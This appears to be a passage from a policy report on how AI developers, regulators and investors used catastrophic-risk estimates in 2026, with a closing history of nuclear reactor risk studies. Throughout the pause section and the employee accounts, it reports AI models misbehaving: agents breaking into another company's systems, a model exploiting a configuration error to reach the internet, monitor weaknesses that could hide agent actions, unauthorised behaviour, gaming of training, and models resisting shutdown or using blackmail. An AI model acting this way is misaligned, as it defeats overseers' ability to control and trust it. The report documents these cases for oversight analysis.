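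In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR based its estimate of the pace partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the previous estimate was about 1.7 and that data from newer internal models raised it. Outsiders who saw only the released models would therefore have underestimated the speedup.

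The interval includes 2, so this measurement cannot settle whether the pace has doubled. The answer also depends on whether to count the whole speed-up or only the part that AI caused. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Counting only 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives a pace of about 1.7, which is below 2. The baseline matters too. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy in early 2026 referred to the pace of 2018 to 2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was already 1.2 times as fast as in those earlier years, the current pace would be about 2.3 times the older one.

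Specialists can reach different conclusions from the same data. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's findings but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

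Outsiders can do little to resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too. In May, METR could describe the survey questions, so readers could see how little the answers proved. METR had much better evidence in November, but readers have to take its interpretation largely on trust.

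## What decisions to pause or withhold models in 2026 rested on

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paused work on AI models or held models back. Such decisions cause delays and cost money, so they are better evidence of what influences a developer than policy documents are. The companies mostly cited incidents or test results as their reasons, and none of the explanations described below includes an estimated probability of catastrophe.

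### OpenAI's training pauses

On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had suspended its staff's access to an unreleased model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests did not capture. OpenAI built new tests based on these failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this hurt its own research. thezvi replied that it was bad news for such a decision to count as good news.

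The longer pauses followed a break-in that month, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

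OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, then fixed the flaws they found. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them.

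That is a modest standard for restarting, since it leaves room for routes that take some effort, and it depends on the monitors. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

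### The tests of Astra

After only a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. When it announced this on August 7, it also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to place Astra at that level. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by specialists, Astra also overcame the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

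OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development would not have applied if the tests had put Astra clearly below the Critical level. The designation delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company limited access to the most advanced abilities.

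OpenAI judged the risk that remained after its safeguards, but each figure it published describes a single safeguard. In tests of attempts to get around the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. If each of those requests enabled five times as much damage because Astra is more capable, that would cancel out the improvement. OpenAI's other filters should reduce the risk further, but its announcement gives no estimate of the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place.

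OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If there had been 100 independent tests, for example, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Models that stayed inside the companies

The clearest case in which evidence about a model's conduct, rather than its abilities, stopped a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release four weeks after describing its predecessor, Astra, as the company's most aligned model to date. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on September 28. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes it to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised about unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI confirmed that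 it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2, an internal model covered by its August Risk Report, probably had little to do with danger. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Its staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so withholding it from customers does not reduce the risks from internal use. Those risks account for several of the pathways to harm in Anthropic's risk model.

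Two other decisions followed incidents in cybersecurity tests. In an August 31 post on improving its alignment and security efforts, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. At Meta, a Muse model had gained access to another company's systems after a testing contractor's error connected it to the internet. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His explanation is too general to show whether the incident, a test result or something else was decisive.

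### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

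Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. He said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The restart therefore depends on the executives' satisfaction rather than a stated score or probability.

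Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The delay gives staff time to find problems before a flawed model can influence its successors. The waiting period is the same for every model, so a higher risk estimate would not lengthen it.

### Whether a probability would have changed the decisions

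| Announced or reported in 2026 | Decision | Evidence given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI suspends staff access to a long-running model | Failures during internal use | OpenAI |
| August 7 | OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stricter controls | Capability tests and expert assessments | OpenAI |
| August 14 | Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 | None; the company calls the model exploratory | Axios |
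| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause | An incident and capability tests | OpenAI |
| August 31 | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations | Incidents | Anthropic |
| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and restricts access | Capability tests and expert assessments | OpenAI, Axios |
| September 15 | Meta says it delayed a Muse model | Unspecified safety and security concerns | ETV Bharat |
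| Late September | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | An incident | The Straits Times |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | *Wall Street Journal*, KTVU |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | None; the company wants a higher standard of safety | Mathur |

Estimates of catastrophic probability predated these decisions. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI would end humanity within 30 years. Amodei had given his 25% estimate in 2025. But the companies kept training for months after both estimates became public, so these figures can hardly explain why OpenAI paused in late July rather than in June. They also concern the whole industry over many years, and a two-week pause at one company would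 barely change them.

In the November essay, as KTVU quotes it, Amodei wrote that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not attach a probability to this. Anthropic continued after he put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, so that estimate evidently was not high enough to make it stop. A higher one might be, but nobody outside the company can say how high it would have to be.

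Arguably, the developers did not need a probability of catastrophe. When an agent escapes from a test environment, the company should repair the environment whether it thinks the chance is 0.1% or 10%. An incident also gives direct evidence that a safeguard can fail, which a forecast of catastrophe does not.

An estimate could matter more for deciding how long to pause. Suppose, as an invented example, that a serious incident would cause $10 billion in damage and that a pause costs the company $100 million a week. If training without the new safeguards carries a 0.1% chance of such an incident each week, pausing prevents $10 million of expected damage a week, a tenth of what it costs. If the chance is 2%, pausing prevents $200 million a week and is worth the cost. The break-even point is 1%. OpenAI acknowledges that its security work brought "great cost and delays", but it has not published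 a comparison of this kind for its two-week pause.

OpenAI uses some numbers in deciding when to pause an activity. If its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule limits their discretion without requiring an estimate of how much harm would follow. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

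### Unpublished estimates and selective reasons

The companies may have had probability estimates that they did not publish. In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" once its safeguards are in place. Its staff should therefore have assessed that likelihood before releasing Astra, although they may not have expressed it as a number. Anthropic, for example, had already used a probabilistic model that it never described to set its cut-offs for biological uplift.

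A company might keep its estimate of the probability of severe harm private because critics could quote a 1% chance against it, injured parties could cite the figure in court, and the calculation might show attackers which safeguards are weakest. The lack of a published figure is still weak evidence that no precise estimate exists. OpenAI published refusal rates and test scores in its case for releasing Astra, and a low, well-supported probability of harm would have strengthened that case.

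Published reasons can also be true but selective. OpenAI's October account of the September pause centred on a configuration error in its research systems. According to InfoCom, TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of incidents that included unauthorised access to government websites. When OpenAI later proposed common safety standards, it cited the pause and stressed that it had stopped despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, so OpenAI had an interest in presenting the pause as responsible and harmful to its competitive position. Zuckerberg, by contrast, mentioned Meta's delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

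Anthropic's November delay could have had causes other than the stated one. That month, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. This would be a good reason to slow down, but no published account connects it to the delay. Anthropic had also gone public on November 19, and Scripps News notes that the company is under pressure to reconcile its safety values with Wall Street's expectations. A delay might reassure investors about safety but worry them about revenue, so the motive can't be inferred from the timing.

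### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI has proposed a procedure that could leave a better record of such decisions. On September 28, while its training was paused, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required for some releases.

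OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, whereas the earlier *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to decisions about both development and deployment.

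The guidelines would give several senior managers a veto over each training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. They would read the same document and work for the same company, so they would probably miss many of the same flaws. If each of three reviewers had a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time if their judgments were independent, and more often if they tended to miss the same flaws. Research managers would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously but could also discourage them from recording doubts.

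Some of the proposed rules contain numbers that would directly affect a decision. Under one rule, developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and block the run if the rate reached a set level. Under another, training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. A company can apply both rules without estimating the probability of catastrophe, but reviewers still need some standard of acceptable risk to judge whether the whole argument justifies continuing.

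Training resumed three days after OpenAI published the guidelines. OpenAI said it restarted because it had made repairs, run security tests, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. In November it said it had introduced safety cases, but it is not publicly known whether the reviewers had a completed one on October 1. If OpenAI keeps dated drafts and records of vetoes, they could show which evidence changed a decision.

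### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's spring review of Anthropic's staff survey reveals the most about how a company used a number internally. METR could trace how Anthropic used 16 answers to support a published risk rating. METR's later reports on Anthropic used richer evidence, but redactions prevent readers from following the reasoning in the same way. Readers learn more even from these reviews about whether the evidence supported a conclusion than about whether a different one would have changed Anthropic's plans.

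Staff accounts of release debates concern actual choices but are harder to verify. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. According to unwire.hk's summary of that report, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), people at Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing whether to keep their most capable models internal or offer them only for particular uses. Some researchers think they can solve the safety problems, while others want to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that some employees fear executives will put commercial interests first.

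In these summaries, the employees argue about whether anyone can control the models, which sometimes hide their reasoning or get around safety restrictions to score higher in training. They do not describe a meeting in which a probability settled the matter. But worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and an employee who knows about a research problem may never see the papers that executives receive.

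The pilot review by METR and Redwood is weaker evidence on this question, although its findings come from direct inspection. It shows that OpenAI's safeguards had flaws and that OpenAI responded to outside criticism, but not what the company would have done if the reviewers had found fewer problems. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines are weaker evidence still, because they describe how decisions should be made rather than how they were made.

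Individual statements of alarm are the weakest evidence of how companies use risk estimates. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, report his claim that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed. If he is right, many employees privately hold high estimates of catastrophic risk. Yet the companies continue to build more capable models, so such beliefs are evidently not enough to stop development.

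Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could provide better evidence than any of these accounts. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November, Amodei called for legislation to require them. To find out how a company uses risk estimates, they would need to see the papers that executives received before a decision, including rejected options and earlier drafts. They would also need the right to publish some of what they learned. Even a list of when staff completed each risk estimate and when executives made the related decision would help outsiders, and it need not contain technical secrets.

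## What the law asks developers to estimate

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to assess and report on catastrophic risks. Regulators can demand some of the documents that executives read before a release, which outsiders can rarely see. None of the three jurisdictions has set a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must stop.

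### The steps in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to the public or the economy. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They follow the same steps for each.

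| Step | What the company must do | Form the result can take |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Describe the pathways by which the model could cause the harm | Scenarios, with or without numbers |
| Risk estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm | Figures, bands or words |
| Acceptance criteria | Define risk tiers and justify how they keep the risk acceptable | Measurable levels of capability, with or without risk estimates |
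| Forecast | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | For example, a range of dates or a probability distribution |
| Decision | Apply the criteria with a safety margin and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | A written justification for the EU's AI Office |

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the first two steps as a major advance on companies' earlier practice. But the Code allows the estimate to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Its examples range from the word "moderate" to a matrix with a percentage range and a sum in euros. If a company reported a 1% to 5% chance of between €100 million and €1 billion in damage, the AI Office could calculate an expected loss of €1 million to €50 million and compare it with the next model's. It could not do this with an estimate of "moderate", which the Code also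 accepts.

The estimate may also have little influence on the release decision. Companies must define their tiers by what a model can do, and they can choose whether to include risk estimates too. A company could therefore estimate the probability of harm carefully and then decide on the release by capability alone. Each company also sets its own tiers and safety margin, although at least one tier must be higher than its model has reached.

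The forecast is the easiest part to check later. Suppose a company estimated a 10% chance of passing the next tier within a year for each of the four dangers, and then passed three of them. If the forecasts were accurate and the four outcomes independent, the chance of that happening would be less than 1%. A single jump in general ability could cause all three, so one year of misses would be only weak evidence of poor forecasting. But the Code requires the safety margin to reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, and repeated misses would give the AI Office grounds to demand a larger margin.

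The AI Office receives the full report on each model. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### What signing does

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act's duties on systemic risk, while a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

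The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion is about $138 million.

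With these powers, the Commission can ask for the reasoning behind a rating of "moderate" and test the model. The powers are so new that it is not yet clear what kind of estimate the Commission would reject.

### State laws in America

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally.

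SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but its only requirement on probability is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The law would not stop a developer from releasing a model whether it estimated the chance of such an incident at 0.01% or 5% a year.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now largely follows California's. The bill that New York legislators first passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It specified no probability either, but it would have given estimates a legal role. American courts sometimes judge whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a $10 million safeguard that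 removed a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage would clearly be worth its cost, because it would prevent $50 million in expected harm. The final law dropped the ban, although victims can still sue for negligence once the harm has happened.

### What an auditor could test

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it finished them before release, and whether the published summary matches the internal results. If the company used a risk estimate, the auditor could repeat the calculation and confirm that the experts gave the answers attributed to them.

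An auditor could also test safeguards directly, for example by looking for gaps like the one in Anthropic's biological filters. If an unfiltered contractor platform carried 5% of a company's traffic, a random sample of 60 conversations would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from that platform. The auditor would have to sample from all traffic rather than from the filters' own logs, because a gap like this can also disable logging, as it did at Anthropic.

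An auditor could not establish whether the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 1% a year, or find a company in breach of a promise that it "may consider" pausing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that audits lead organisations to reshape their work so that it produces records auditors can check. AI developers might respond to audits by keeping more dated records of decisions, which would be useful, but they might also choose tests that are easy to document over tests that could reveal something new.

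### How companies changed their documents

xAI stated in its December 2025 framework that the document complied with California's law. The framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and lists information that it "may publish". It also judges that xAI's models "generally pose an acceptable risk" of nuclear and radiological misuse, without defining acceptable.

In the June 30, 2026 version of its safety framework, xAI promised estimates, risk tiers and a safety margin, all of which are also elements of the EU Code. The Commission's enforcement powers began five weeks later. The resemblance suggests that the Code shaped xAI's revision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had said that the Code's safety chapter might influence expectations well beyond the EU.

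xAI dropped its two numerical cut-offs in the same revision. If that was a material change under SB 53, xAI had to publish a justification within 30 days, and it may have done so in a separate document. Outsiders can look for that justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks, argues that without such explanations it is hard to tell a reasonable revision from a weaker commitment.

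In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go further than the law or differ from it. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. This separation lets companies keep ambitious or experimental commitments that their lawyers might otherwise remove, but regulators may be unable to enforce those commitments. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the fines apply only to the compliance document, Anthropic could break a commitment in its voluntary policy without being fined.

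### Risk disclosures to investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, securities law also required it to tell investors what made the shares risky. Investors can sue if a company's registration statement is false or omits something material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Companies therefore have to consider both but don't have to publish a figure for either.

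Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes passages about models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail.

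In other passages, Anthropic says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that they will be correct, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's admission that it may discover some abilities only after release. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* cites a warning that the damage from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. None of the passages these outlets quote gives a probability.

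Despite the length of the list, thezvi finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on November 18, the day Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). But the filing's cover states that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

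Securities law also counts only the harm to investors. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $15 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $15 billion a year, but shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss would be at most $1.5 billion a year. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the risks to everyone else.

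Anthropic's August risk ratings of "low" are compatible with the prospectus, which lists what might go wrong but not how likely it is. The law also gives the company a reason to make the list long, since leaving out a danger could lead to a lawsuit and including a remote one has almost no downside.

### Honest estimates or defensible documents

Legal duties could make estimates more honest because someone can check them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company's internal analysis put a risk at 2% a year and it published a figure below 0.1%, its own files would be evidence against it. Research on company filings gives this view some support. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them, and that investors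 took the disclosures into account. But those were mostly familiar business risks, which investors can judge from experience.

The opposing view is that such duties reward documents that are easy to defend. The company with the 2% estimate could publish the word "low", which would be hard to prove false. California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Securities law treats opinions similarly. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides facts about its basis. A company that writes "We believe the risk is low" is therefore fairly safe from liability if it has investigated the risk, and much less so if it has ignored its own contrary evidence.

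A company's honest risk analysis can even count against it in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more if it had first weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives at stake. An AI developer that expected jurors to react this way would have a reason to avoid writing down a probability, even if the number would improve its decision.

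In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A numerical condition would have left less room for this argument.

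Regulators may adopt the companies' own idea of good practice. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this in American employment law, where employers responded to vague anti-discrimination rules by creating policies and grievance procedures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues showed that judges increasingly treated such procedures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. The same could happen in AI law, because the EU Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods of estimation and California law requires developers to describe how they use industry best practices. If every leading developer rates its risks in words rather than numbers, regulators could come to accept that method.

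So far, there is more evidence that companies have adopted defensible wording than that they have become more honest, but this evidence does not show that the laws caused the change. SaferAI found vague risk tolerances in frameworks that were mostly written before SB 53 took effect. xAI's revision is one example of a change made under the new rules, and it is evidence of both. Only the companies and the AI Office can compare the confidential reports with the public ones.

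Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of vague wording by requiring companies to give a numerical range for catastrophic risk and reasons for it. Companies could file the range confidentially. The law could protect a company from liability for an honest error, but not for publishing a lower figure than the one its executives used. California law already includes confidential filings, a good-faith exemption and a ban on misleading statements, but it does not require a numerical range.

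## Accident probabilities for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nobody can yet compare an AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk with an actual catastrophe. American nuclear regulators and NASA both estimated the probability of a disastrous accident before one occurred, and official reviews later examined how those estimates had been made and used. The nuclear regulators' study also established the methods that Wisakanto and colleagues and SaferAI have since adapted to AI.

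### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1950s and 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. It required designers to prepare for a list of "credible" accidents and relied on engineers' judgement that anything worse was too unlikely to matter. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the present regulator, reports that the commission's studies of a worst-case accident predicted alarming damage, but that it had no realistic estimate of how likely such an accident was. A contractor suggested figures between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year, which the commission recognised as far too optimistic. The commission did not publish a 1965 update of its damage estimates. When Senator Mike Gravel asked for the update in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study.

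Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited Rasmussen, wondered whether they dared to begin before they knew how. About 60 people worked on the study over three years.

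The study used event trees to trace accidents forwards from a first failure. In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. If the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core melts once in 100,000 reactor-years. If the containment building lets radioactive material escape in one meltdown out of ten, a large release happens once in a million reactor-years.

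A fault tree traces the failure of a system, such as a reactor's emergency cooling, back to its possible causes. The cooling might fail because a shared valve sticks or because two pumps both stop. If the valve sticks 0.75% of the time and each pump independently fails 5% of the time, both pumps fail together 0.25% of the time, and the cooling fails about 1% of the time. Analysts can take the valve and pump figures from maintenance records even if the whole system has never failed.

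The failures may be connected, as with the steps of a cyberattack. If a maintenance mistake disabled both at once 1% of the time, the chance of the cooling failing would roughly double. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to underestimate because it does not show up in the records for single parts.

Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for the 100 reactors it expected by 1980. The team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five either way. It also estimated that 100 reactors were no more likely than meteorites to kill 1,000 people in one accident, but it counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later deaths from cancer.

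The team left it to society to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC was less careful, calling the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks" in its press release.

### The Lewis committee and the regulator's response

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed the physicist Harold Lewis and six other experts to review it. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. Some of the data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and outsiders could hardly follow the calculations well enough to check them.

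The committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, but had probably also underestimated common-cause failures. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were.

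One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by operating experience. In 1975, reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record alone shows only, with 95% confidence, that meltdowns happen less than once in about 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, so most of the assurance came from the model.

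The power industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed about the direction of the errors. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were probably quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable (NRC, 1979). It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs or rank possible accidents if they took the committee's criticisms into account. The NRC also ordered a review of past licensing decisions that had relied on the study, and supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment where the data were good enough.

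The statement contains unusually direct evidence that the study was used to legitimise nuclear power. Lewis had told the commissioners that the executive summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and did not summarise the report. His committee also found that the NRC had neglected the study's more useful results. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human errors among the important sources of risk, but the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The NRC had instead publicised the estimate of total risk, which was the study's least reliable figure.

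### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump failed, and a valve that opened to relieve pressure stuck open. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping and shut down pumps they needed. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

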